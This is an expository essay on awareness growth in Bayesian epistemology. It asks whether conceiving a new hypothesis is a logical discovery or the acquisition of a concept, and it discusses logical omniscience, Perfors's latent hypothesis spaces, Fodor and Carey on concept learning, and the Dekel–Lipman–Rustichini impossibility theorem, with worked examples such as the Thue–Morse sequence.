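# Unawareness as a failure to compute: is conceiving a new hypothesis a logical discovery?

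## Not knowing, not having worked out, and not having thought of

An agent is unaware of a hypothesis if it has never conceived of it, which is different from being uncertain whether it is true. No physicist in 1850 was unsure whether general relativity was true, because nobody had thought of it. When an agent conceives of a hypothesis, outcome or option that had never occurred to it, philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. Awareness growth is a problem for Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of how strongly a rational agent should believe things, because the theory has an exact rule for responding to new evidence but none for responding to new ideas.

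One proposal is that conceiving a hypothesis adds nothing new, because the agent's starting beliefs already determined how probable the hypothesis was and the agent hadn't calculated it. Thinking of a theory would then be a logical discovery, like calculating a distant digit of pi. Economists usually hold instead that the agent lacked the concepts it needed to state the hypothesis.

### Credences and how evidence changes them

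A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a statement, a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. The first applies to an agent's credences at a single moment. It uses a state space, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The agent's credences in these possibilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, and its credence in any statement must equal the sum of its credences in the possibilities where the statement holds.

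The second norm, conditionalisation, governs how credences change in response to evidence. An agent starts from a prior, its credences before it takes account of the evidence. On learning E, it sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to 0, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The new credence in X is P(X and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

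Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives an example in which you sort people's politics into liberal, centrist and conservative, and your credences about your friend Jan are 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, conditionalising changes your credences to 3/5, 2/5 and 0, which keeps liberal one and a half times as probable as centrist. Suppose instead that you learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept *leftist*, which adds a fourth possibility for Jan's politics. What credence should it get, and which of your old credences should fall?

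Conditionalisation cannot raise the credence of a new hypothesis above 0 if the agent was already certain that one of the old ones was true. Suppose an agent has credence 1 in "X or Y", and Z is a rival incompatible with both. Credences in incompatible statements cannot add up to more than 1, so P(Z) = 0. After the agent learns evidence E, the credence in Z is P(Z and E) / P(E). The numerator cannot exceed P(Z), so the new credence is also 0, even if E fits Z perfectly and fits X and Y very badly.

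This matters because people constantly need to do such a thing. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and about three in ten thousand for the careless one, so if she began undecided, she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable. Instead, she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. She orders no more food and takes the five results she already has as support for the new idea. That seems sensible, but a standard Bayesian model of her, in which the two kitchen hypotheses share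 all the credence, gives contamination a probability of 0 both before and after the tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn grant that one might prefer to call her credence undefined, since she had never considered contamination, but an undefined credence is no better a starting point for conditionalisation than zero.

Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post, reproduces an old exchange in which the statistician Dennis Lindley treats every Bayesian result as conditional on there being nothing new. If somebody comes up with a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, Lindley adds, "well of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objects that this would be inconsistent. Lindley was surely right that any working scientist would bring the hypothesis in, but the Bayesian updating rule doesn't cover that step or determine how much credence the new hypothesis should receive.

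### Logical omniscience

The same theory has a second well-known embarrassment. Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes, and it follows from the first norm in a few lines. Suppose A implies B. Then B holds in every possibility where A holds, and perhaps in some others, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be any theorem of arithmetic. B holds in every possibility, so A trivially implies it, and P(B) must be at least P(A), which is 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A perfect Bayesian is as sure of the claim's truth or falsity, whichever is correct, as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of one in ten, but the theory allows only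 0 or 1. An agent who starts at the wrong extreme cannot correct the mistake, because conditionalisation never moves a credence away from 0 or 1.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives two reasons why anyone would accept such a demand. First, people originally used the theory for simple problems, such as estimating a coin's bias from twenty tosses, where the logical relations are easy to survey and the demand is easy to meet. Second, the best arguments for the first norm also support omniscience. On the Dutch book argument, for example, an agent is irrational if its credences commit it to bets that lose money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.1 in a theorem will sell, for eleven cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true, and so loses 89 cents in every logically possible world.

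Pettigrew imagines a student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to test Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is a logical truth, but intuitively the student is not irrational to be unsure of it at first, or to grow surer as each of the four rows comes out true. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking took up the puzzle in 1967 and called it entirely general. He replied to the betting argument that the worlds that count are those the agent has not yet ruled out, some of which may be logically impossible. The student who has not finished the table has not ruled out a world where the formula fails, and so does not face a loss in every world that counts.

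### A hidden coin, a digit and an unheard-of idea

An agent with a question in mind can therefore fail to know the answer for two reasons: it lacks evidence, or it has not done the reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate both with a computer whose program you know but whose output you do not. If the output depends on a coin tossed out of your sight, you cannot work out how the coin fell and have to look. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, you can work out the answer without looking at anything, given enough paper. Their theory, logical induction, gives an agent in the second situation credences that behave like prices in a market for unproved sentences.

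In both cases you can state what you do not know, and you could quote even odds on the coin and on the digit. A person who has never met the concept *leftist* cannot quote odds on Jan's being one, and asking them for the odds would end this kind of ignorance. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014), a survey of the formal models, describes unawareness as a lack of conception and not a lack of information. An unaware agent therefore does not disbelieve the hypothesis either, because thinking that Jan is not a leftist also requires the concept. The agent may suspect that it has overlooked something, but it cannot say what, so it has nothing in particular to look up or calculate.

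Real episodes mix these conditions, which is partly why philosophers disagree about them. In 1915 Einstein had a new theory of gravity and worked out that it implied the odd drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His confidence in the theory rightly rose, though he had made no new observation. A standard defence of conditionalisation is that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the old data, and conditionalised on it. This reply gives up logical omniscience and treats the episode as a case of working something out.

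The philosopher John Earman tested the reply with a variant, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a physics student first hears of general relativity when she is told that it accounts for Mercury's orbit. Her credence in Newton's theory drops. But she had never considered whether general relativity accounts for the orbit and been less than certain that it does, so she had no lower credence for the news to raise. Wenmackers and Romeijn similarly complain that a recent version of the reply presupposes that the agent already gives the new theory a credence. Anyone who wants to treat the student's case as one of working something out has to maintain that, in some sense, she already gave general relativity a credence.

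### Eight bits and a late idea

A smaller example keeps the physics out of the way. An agent watches a device print eight bits:

0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1

The agent has considered two hypotheses: that the device tosses a fair coin for each bit, and that it tosses a biased coin that gives 1 three times in four. It began with credence 1/2 in each. The sequence has four 1s and four 0s, so its probability is (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, if the coin is fair, and (3/4)⁴ × (1/4)⁴, or about 1/809, if it is biased. Conditionalisation leaves the agent with credence 0.76 in the fair coin and 0.24 in the biased one, so it thinks the next bit has a 56% chance of being a 1.

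Then it has a third idea. Counting from 0, bit *n* is 1 when *n* has an odd number of 1s in binary, and 0 otherwise.

| *n* | *n* in binary | Number of 1s | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | 3 | 1 |

The rule, whose output is called the Thue–Morse sequence, fits every bit. It therefore gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, which is 256 times what the fair coin gives it. It also makes the next bit certain to be a 1, since 8 is 1000 in binary. If the agent had assigned a thousandth of its prior to this rule and split the rest evenly between the coins, the eight bits would have raised the rule's probability to 28%. But the agent assigned it no prior probability, so conditionalisation keeps it at 0.

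The agent had the idea without seeing a ninth bit, and we can describe what happened in three ways. We can say that it learned that the bits it had already seen fit a certain pattern, though they had fit it all along. We can say that it computed something. Checking the rule takes a little counting, and the rule is a program of a line or two that a machine listing all short programs would eventually have printed. Or we can say that it gained a concept. This last description suits an agent that had never thought of numbers as having binary digits, or that could describe devices only by their chances of printing a 1. It is a much worse fit for an agent that had done binary arithmetic for years and had never thought to apply it here. The story leaves open which kind of agent this is.

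### Two accounts of what was missing

On the computational account, the agent's prior already determined a probability for the rule, but the agent had not done the computation that would have made it aware of the rule. Its unawareness was an ordinary failure of logical omniscience, like not knowing a distant digit of pi.

On the language-based account, the agent lacked the concepts needed to state the rule, so the rule was not in its state space and the agent assigned it no credence, not even a low one. The agent reasons without error within the language it has, and awareness growth enlarges that language.

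West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, defends the first account. In his main example, I know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms per calorie. You point out that a campaign against beef may therefore increase the number of days animals spend in factory farms. I already had every fact, and West observes that conditioning "has no slot for this kind of update", but I seem right to change my mind. He is answering DiGiovanni (2025), who in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* regards unawareness as a further challenge beyond uncertainty, because we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and so the usual weighing of outcomes by their probabilities suits such choices badly. The second account comes from economics. Schipper explains that computer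 scientists first built formal models of awareness mainly to represent reasoners who are not logically omniscient, whereas economists wanted agents who lack a concept but make no other mistake.

The choice between the accounts matters in practice for an agent that has committed in advance. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior, whatever it has since observed. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that would have changed its choice of policy, for instance that the opponent it meant to face down is of a type that never gives way. If its prior already covered that possibility, the agent misjudged which policy was best from that prior, and changing course looks like correcting a calculation. But it also looks like acting on a discovery made after the commitment, which the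 agent had resolved not to do. If the prior had no room for the possibility, the agent made no such miscalculation, and it needs a new prior before it can work out what it should have committed to. Macé and colleagues favour revising the prior and choosing again, and they distinguish this revision from conditionalisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose post on races to commit first they quote, doubted in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that the distinction is so clear. He pointed out that agents that are not logically omniscient have to build up their hypotheses gradually, by reasoning, and can still race one another to commit while they do so.

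## The argument that the prior already contained the hypothesis

The computational account depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The agent has a method that determines a credence for every sentence of its language.
2. The new hypothesis is a sentence of that language.
3. The agent had not applied the method to that sentence.

If all three are true, an agent that conceives of a hypothesis discovers the credence its method already gave that hypothesis, rather than creating a new credence. Similarly, someone who knows long multiplication has a method that determines the product of 4,817 and 392, even if they have never multiplied them.

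### A prior written as a recipe

The argument is easiest to check for an agent whose method we can write down. Take the agent watching the device that printed 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and suppose that its prior comes from a recipe for generating hypotheses at random. With probability 124/125 the recipe produces one of the two coins, each as likely as the other. With probability 1/125 it produces a rule of the form "bit *n* is 1 when E is odd, and 0 otherwise", with one of these in place of E:

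- *n* itself, with probability 1/2
- "the number of 1s in E written in binary", with probability 1/4
- "half of E, rounded down", with probability 1/4

The last two options contain another E, so the recipe makes the same choice again, and repeats it until the choice falls on *n*.

To get the Thue–Morse rule, the recipe has to choose a rule rather than a coin, then the number of 1s, then *n*. The rule's prior is therefore 1/125 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/1000, whether or not anybody has thought of it. The recipe can produce infinitely many other rules, but each gets at least one of the eight bits wrong. Conditionalising on the bits leaves only the two coins and the Thue–Morse rule, which again has a credence of about 28%.

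An agent that has so far evaluated only the coins will report credences of 0.76 and 0.24 and be mistaken about what its own method implies. On the computational account, all unawareness is a mistake of this kind.

Without the option of counting 1s, the recipe can only halve *n* repeatedly, and every rule it produces copies out one of the binary digits of *n*. No series of choices leads to the Thue–Morse rule, so premise 2 is false and no further computation will produce it. Yet an agent with this shorter recipe could have reported the same credences in the two coins, so nobody could tell from those reports which of the agents had merely failed to compute something.

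### Four meanings of "already"

We aren't given an explicit procedure for computing a person's credences, so the claim that their prior already determined a credence could mean any of four things. How plausible the premises are depends on which is meant.

The credence might be stored in the person's memory. *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (de Canson 2020) describes a thirsty man who picks up a glass of water while thinking about something else. He believes that there is water in the glass, although he is paying no attention to the fact. Stored credences of this kind exist, but premise 1 can't be about them, because a language with "and" and "not" has infinitely many sentences and a finite memory can store only finitely many credences. Premise 3 doesn't suit them either, because a person who has stored a credence only needs to remember it, with no calculation.

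The person might instead have a procedure that would generate the credence, like the agent with the recipe. A short procedure can cover infinitely many sentences, so premise 1 can be true of a finite agent. Premise 2 then depends on what the procedure can express, and premise 3 is an ordinary fact about how far the agent has got in running it. This meaning suits the argument best, but it makes premise 1 a substantial claim about how the agent works, and that claim needs evidence in the case of human beings.

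A weaker claim is that the person is disposed to settle on a credence if someone raises the hypothesis. Premise 1 is then true of most people for most sentences they understand, provided that a credence need not be one exact number, and premise 3 means only that nobody had raised the hypothesis. Premise 2 becomes a problem when raising the hypothesis involves teaching a concept. If you have to explain to someone what a leftist is before they can tell you how likely Jan is to be one, their answer is poor evidence of what they thought before you explained it.

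Finally, the credence might be what an ideal version of the person would have. West uses this meaning in his formal argument, which treats an agent's current estimate as an estimate of the verdict its idealised self would reach. Premise 3 is then trivially true, since no real agent can do all the reasoning of an ideal one. But the method in premise 1 no longer belongs to the agent, and premise 2 depends on what the idealisation changes. If the ideal version has unlimited computing power but the same concepts, it may be as unable to state the hypothesis as the original. If it also has every concept the original lacks, premise 2 is true by stipulation, which rules out the language-based account without arguing against it. There are also rival ideals, such as the limit that a logical inductor's credences approach, or a universal prior that weights every program by its length. It isn't obvious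 why either should be the standard for the credences of someone who has never used it.

### Latent and explicit hypotheses

The best evidence that learners have suitable procedures comes from psychologists who model learning as Bayesian inference. Critics complain that these models involve no real learning, because the modeller specifies every hypothesis in advance and the data only shift probability among them. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, answers by distinguishing two hypothesis spaces. The latent hypothesis space contains every hypothesis the learner can represent. The explicit hypothesis space contains those the learner is actually considering, and can therefore test and compare.

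Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with an infinite supply of paper. The typewriter's latent space is everything it could type, which includes *The Tempest* before anybody types it but not a Vermeer painting or a poem in Russian. Its explicit space is the pages that someone has typed, and you can read, edit or burn only those. The latent space exists as long as some procedure would generate its members, even if nobody has listed them. In these terms, the computational account is that an unaware agent has the hypothesis in its latent space but not in its explicit one.

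Perfors argues that it is incoherent to think of learning as adding a hypothesis that was missing even from the latent space. If some process explains how the hypothesis entered, that process defines a larger latent space that already contained it. For example, if a workshop can fit a typewriter with Cyrillic keys, the larger space already includes Russian poems. If no process explains how the hypothesis entered, it appeared at random, and there is nothing for a science of learning to study.

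Hierarchical Bayesian models spread credence over general theories as well as the specific ones they generate, so a prior can cover hypotheses that nobody has listed. In one example, the learner's general theory is that behaviours cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms, with no direct links from behaviours to symptoms. The theory allows any number of diseases but makes networks with more of them less probable. The learner then notices that people who work in a certain factory tend to have chest pain. Suppose that every link through a known disease would also predict correlations that don't occur. The best remaining network has a new disease between the factory and the pain. The learner had never considered that disease, but doesn't have to invent a prior for the network, because the general theory implies one. Earman called the arrival of such a theory a "weak revolution" and reserved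 "strong revolution" for the arrival of a theory that had no place in the old space.

The typewriter is a less complete analogy than the disease model, because a typewriter can produce *The Tempest* without assigning it a probability. Premise 1 needs a latent prior in addition to the latent space, which is all that premise 2 needs. A Bayesian model supplies both, because the process that generates its hypotheses also determines how probable they are. Perfors maintains that every learner that generalises at all has some prior, including a neural network, whose architecture and learning rule make some hypotheses easier to reach than others. But if people have a prior, it would most likely be implicit in this way, and an implicit prior is much harder to read off than 1/1000.

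### Fodor, Carey and the kangaroo

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued on similar grounds that nobody can learn a concept. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the argument. To learn the concept *magnetic* by testing hypotheses, a child must consider a hypothesis about magnetic things, which requires being able to think about magnetic things. But then she already has the concept, so she isn't learning it. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post defending the argument, sums it up as "no induction without a hypothesis space". In his early work, Fodor concluded that most of our concepts are innate, including *carburettor*.

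Few people have agreed with him that far, but the argument seems to support premise 2. If an agent can test a new hypothesis as soon as it thinks of it, the agent must already have had the means to express it.

The argument relies on Fodor's assumptions that all learning consists of confirming hypotheses and that a learner can build new concepts only by combining old ones logically. The psychologist Susan Carey rejects both assumptions, and *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey 2014) offers the indigo bunting as a counterexample to them. Indigo buntings steer by the stars when they migrate, and as nestlings they learn which way is north by watching which point the night sky turns around. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around an arbitrary point, the birds later steered by that point. A scientist can describe the huge range of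 star patterns that a bunting could have learned to treat as north, but the bird doesn't represent these alternatives or choose among them.

The bunting has something like a latent space without a latent prior. The Earth's axis shifts over thousands of years, and Vega will eventually replace Polaris as the North Star. A nestling could learn to steer by Vega, but before it has watched the sky, there is no fact about how probable it considers Vega to be the North Star. Something similar may happen with concepts. On Carey's account, someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form the concept of an animal of the same kind as that one, without defining it in terms of earlier concepts or selecting it from a set of candidates. Until then, she argues, they could not think about kangaroos at all.

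Carey was replying to the philosopher Georges Rey, who distinguishes the concepts a person can use now from those the person "possesses" because they could eventually acquire them. She calls this kind of possession unproblematic but empty, since nobody doubts that people can acquire the concepts they do acquire. Perfors defends built-in hypothesis spaces, but also calls Fodor's point "true but trivial" if having a concept means only that the brain could represent it.

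This creates a dilemma for premise 2. If an agent's language includes every sentence it could ever come to understand, the premise is trivially true, even of an agent that economists would describe as lacking the concept. If the language includes only what the agent can understand now, the person who has never seen a kangaroo is a counterexample. To avoid this dilemma, a defender of the computational account needs a procedure that produces hypotheses the agent's present concepts can't express and determines their probabilities.

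Deigan discusses a model of children's learning that fits this description, built by the cognitive scientists Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum. In the model, a random grammar, much like the recipe for the device's rules, generates theories, and some of its steps introduce new predicates. For example, a child might divide objects into magnets, which attract each other, and everything else. After some puzzling observations, a random change to her theory adds a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which don't attract one another. The new theory predicts the observations better, so she keeps it, and she now has the concept *magnetic*.

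Deigan argues that the child lacked the concept beforehand. A child can hit on a thought about magnetic things before she has the ability to think about them, just as a hopeless golfer can hit a hole-in-one by luck without having the ability to hit one. Ullman and his co-authors conceded more to Fodor, granting that in one sense the learner starts with all the concepts and only shifts probability between theories. Deigan thinks this concession was unnecessary, because the procedure constructs each theory when it is needed rather than picking it from a stock in the child's head. But the grammar also assigns a prior to every theory it can generate, including the one with the new predicate. So if Deigan is right, an agent can lack a concept, as the language-based account requires, and still have a method that determines a prior for hypotheses that use it.

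### What you would have said if asked

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, argues that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't considered, even in everyday cases where few would claim to have a grammar for the hypotheses. In her example, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and wonder which of them it is, and it doesn't occur to you that there might be another tenant. Then the singer shouts a complaint that reveals there is one. You are only mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks communal, but astonished if you have known Bob and the landlord for years and they have never mentioned anyone else.

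Mahtani reasons that if you had no attitude to the other tenant beforehand, this difference would have no psychological explanation. She concludes that you must have had some attitude, which might have been a credence. She accepts that if it was a credence, many standard examples of unawareness are not examples of unawareness, but she leaves open what to say about radically new concepts.

The difference in surprise shows that something already in your mind was relevant to the question. But you could have worked out on the spot how strange another tenant would be, using only your beliefs about the flat and about how much your friends tell you. That is enough for the computational account, as long as those beliefs and your way of reasoning from them lead to a single answer.

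Dispositions to bet may not establish that you already had a particular credence. Mahtani herself asks when a disposition to bet should count. If somebody offers you a bet on another tenant, the offer makes you think of the other tenant, so we can't tell from your response whether you already had a credence or have just formed one. You might also say 2% to a friend who asks whether a stranger could be living there, and 10% to a letting agent who asks you to list the tenants. You had both dispositions all along. A defender of the computational account can reply that your prior determined a range, from 2% to 10%, and that the question led you to a figure within it. But then your choice of that figure is new, and premise 1 holds only in a weakened form.

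De Canson has a more basic objection to treating dispositions as credences. Someone might think it is raining, hate getting wet, and still be disposed to walk out of the door. This is irrational but clearly possible, whereas it would be impossible if the credence were just a disposition to stay in. De Canson therefore takes credences to be parts of a person's picture of the world that make some actions rational and others not. On that view, a person might accept a bet on any hypothesis you name without having had an opinion about it before you named it.

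Another worry is that the answer may depend on the order in which the agent thinks of things. As the search in Ullman's model runs, it becomes less likely to accept a worse theory on the way to a better one, so it can settle on a theory that is better only than similar ones. Two children with the same grammar and the same observations can therefore end up believing different things.

The natural reply is that order affects how soon an agent gets the right answer, but not what the right answer is. This is provably true of the agent with the recipe. Suppose it has checked, in any order, the 2,047 rules that use at most ten operations. All the longer rules together have a prior of 1/256,000, so even if every one of them fitted all eight bits, they would get only about 0.1% of its credence. West similarly treats an agent's successive estimates as approaching a single idealised verdict, and he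 argues that the weightiest considerations tend to come up early. But this reply assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on the order in which the agent considers ideas. The recipe guarantees this. If a person instead judges each new idea by comparing it with whatever they thought of last, two orders of reflection might lead to two different settled opinions, and neither would be a failed attempt to compute the other.

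### Doing the calculation again

On the computational account, when you notice a new hypothesis, you should go back to your prior, include the hypothesis you left out, and update again on all your evidence. Your previous credences were a poor approximation, and you no more need a special rule to explain the change than to explain correcting a sum. This is how the agent with the recipe gets from 0 to 28% without seeing a ninth bit. It also allows the food inspector to count her five positive tests as evidence that the strips are contaminated.

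The advice is safe only if there was a prior to go back to. A friend might explain, after every movement of the stock market, how the recent news made that movement likely. Each story would fit the latest movement well, so if you gave each one a fairly high prior after hearing it and redid the calculation, you would be persuaded every day. A sensible prior would be low, because your friend could have told a different story about a different movement, but it is hard to judge how low when you already know what happened.

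The recipe avoids this problem because anyone could work out the figure of 1/1000 without looking at the device. The inspector mostly avoids it too, since she presumably knows roughly how often test strips go bad, and a colleague with the same experience who hadn't seen the results could roughly estimate it. Someone who has just invented a new theory of gravity to fit the orbit of Mercury has no such colleague to ask, and might well struggle to say what credence the theory deserved before anyone looked at the orbit.

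### Splitting "something else"

A Bayesian can also allow for new hypotheses without supposing that the agent had a credence in each of them. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, considers someone who has never heard of short stories and has received a wrapped book, which they think might be a novel or a collection of poems. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think orthodox Bayesians can represent the discovery of short stories only with a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the possibilities conceived so far is true. They also think nobody has a principled way to assign the catch-all a credence, so they conclude that the orthodox theory needs amending.

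De Canson replies that orthodox Bayesians were committed to the catch-all anyway. Their state space covers everything that could be the case, and an agent with a credence in "novel or poems" must also have one in its negation, even if the agent never learns of another kind of book. The catch-all also isn't always hard to assess. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the easiest of the three to judge. And a layperson who hears that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand those two no better than "some other theory".

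When the reader learns about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. De Canson calls this the refinement view. Similarly, "poems" splits when someone learns that poems come in prose as well as verse. In both cases the agent can now tell apart possibilities it used to lump together.

The refinement view resembles the computational account, since on both the new hypothesis lay inside the old state space and the agent remains an orthodox Bayesian. They differ over what the old credences determined. Suppose the reader had credence 0.6 in a novel, 0.3 in poems and 0.1 in something else. On the computational account, the reader's method already gave short stories a definite share of that 0.1, perhaps 0.07. On the refinement view, the 0.1 was not divided any further, so there was no share to calculate. The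 reader could have been logically omniscient from the beginning and still have had to learn the distinction.

The difference can have large effects once there is evidence. Suppose the agent watching the device has no recipe and sets aside 1/125 of its prior for "something else". To update on the eight bits, it needs to know how probable they are if something else is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn object to catch-alls partly because they make no definite predictions, so suppose the agent guesses that "something else" gives the bits the same probability as a fair coin does, 1/256. After the eight bits, its credence in "something else" is 1.2%. Then it thinks of the Thue–Morse rule. If it splits the catch-all and leaves its credences in the two coins alone, the rule can receive at most 1.2%.

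The agent with the recipe gave the same rule 28%. In its prior, "something else" consists entirely of rules, and the Thue–Morse rule has an eighth of their weight, so the probability of the bits given "something else" is 1/8. If the agent that guessed 1/256 had this recipe all along, its guess for the catch-all was too low by a factor of 32, and it should correct the mistake. If it had only the catch-all, it made no such mistake and needs some other justification for lowering its credence in the coins.

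## Economic models: perfect reasoning with missing concepts

The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed several logics for people and machines that do not believe every logical truth. In one, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The longer version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that real agents fall short of logical omniscience for several reasons. Economists kept only one, the lack of a concept.

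### Implicit and explicit belief

Fagin and Halpern's model has a set of states and two further ingredients. The first specifies, for each state, which states the agent cannot rule out when it is in that state. The second is a list, again for each state, of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every state it cannot rule out, and explicitly believes it if it is also aware of it:

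explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness

Implicit belief is logically omniscient, for the same reason that a Bayesian's credences are. But the agent does not explicitly believe a consequence of its beliefs if that consequence is missing from its list.

The definition leaves open why a sentence might be missing. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, quote two explanations from the 1988 paper. One is the lack of a concept, as when somebody who has never heard of computers is baffled by a question about the price of personal computers. The other is a lack of computing power, where an agent is aware of a formula if it can "compute whether or not it is true" within some limit on time or memory.

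The model can also represent stranger cases. Schipper points out that an agent's list could include "A and B" without "B and A", which might suit a person who reads search results from the top and stops at the first good one. The model also suits the agent watching the device that prints bits. If we leave the Thue–Morse rule off that agent's list, the model is the same whether the agent has never heard of binary digits or knows all about them and has not tried the rule.

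Economists remove this ambiguity by adding the condition that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. Atomic sentences contain no smaller sentences, and words like "and" and "not" combine them into longer ones. Someone who can think about rain and about whether the shop is open can therefore think about any combination of the two, however long. This excludes the computational kind of unawareness. Schipper concedes that the condition is "not completely innocent", because people sometimes fail to connect thoughts they have separately.

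Schipper also dislikes the notion of implicit knowledge, at least when the agent lacks a concept. Attributing implicit knowledge to such an agent is like having Newton say that he knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it. Some logicians interpret implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware. Schipper replies that becoming aware might change the agent's state of mind, so that what it then knew would no longer match what it had implicitly known.

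This objection is also a problem for the computational account, since a credence that the prior determines but the agent has never worked out is much like implicit knowledge. But Schipper grants that the objection may be weaker for other failures of omniscience, where the implicit knowledge may to some extent be in the agent's mind. A student who knows how to fill in a truth table has something in mind that leads to the answer, whereas Newton had nothing in mind that amounted to relativity.

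### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists usually work directly with states rather than lists of sentences. They represent a fact by an event, the set of states where the fact holds. Ω is the set of all states, and for any event E, ¬E is the set of states outside E. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. K(E) and U(E) are also events, so an agent can know or be unaware of facts about its own knowledge.

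Some economists had hoped to represent unawareness in this setting by dropping negative introspection, the assumption that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example to explain why this was attractive. A person having a house built doesn't foresee that city regulations forbid the planned driveway, as happened to the economist Oliver Hart. They don't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that they know they don't know.

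Dekel and colleagues impose three axioms on unawareness:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- **KU introspection:** KU(E) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular, though it may well know that it is unaware of something.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

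They then add an assumption about knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. A tautology such as "it is raining or it isn't" holds in every state, so necessitation requires the agent to know all tautologies. The proof that unawareness disappears takes four steps:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection

⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E)

= ¬K(Ω), because KU(E) is empty and so ¬KU(E) is Ω

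= ∅, by necessitation.

In words, if you are unaware of E, you are also unaware of your unawareness, so you don't know that you don't know about your unawareness. But under KU introspection, you don't know about your unawareness in any state. That you don't know about it is therefore a tautology of the model, and you know all tautologies. So there is no state in which you are unaware of E.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with Dr Watson. If a man had broken in, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had broken in, the cat would have howled. Watson would understand either noise, but he concludes nothing from silence. On a quiet night he therefore doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because for all he can tell, a man did break in and he does know. He seems to be unaware of the possibility. This happens only on quiet nights, so "Watson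 is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "the night is quiet". Watson always knows that he doesn't know the night is quiet, in the model's sense of quiet. He therefore knows something about his own unawareness, which AU introspection forbids.

### Why ignorance of tautologies does not help

Necessitation is a form of logical omniscience, so someone who thinks of unawareness as a failure to compute will want to reject it. Schipper notes that an agent can miss a tautology either because it hasn't worked it out or because it lacks one of the concepts in it. If either can happen, the last step of the proof fails.

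The second version of the theorem shows that rejecting necessitation isn't enough. It uses monotonicity, the assumption that if E implies F, then an agent that knows E also knows F. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that knows anything must know Ω. The first three steps of the proof still show that an agent unaware of E doesn't know Ω, so that agent knows nothing. For example, a person who has never heard of leftists would not know that it was raining.

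If we give up both assumptions, some state spaces satisfy the three axioms and contain some unawareness. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three states but have another objection to it. Someone who is aware of leftists should at least know that if Jan is a leftist, then Jan is a leftist. That sentence is true in every state, so the event it expresses is Ω. An agent that is aware of something therefore knows Ω. But the proof showed that an agent that is unaware of something doesn't know Ω, so it must be unaware of everything.

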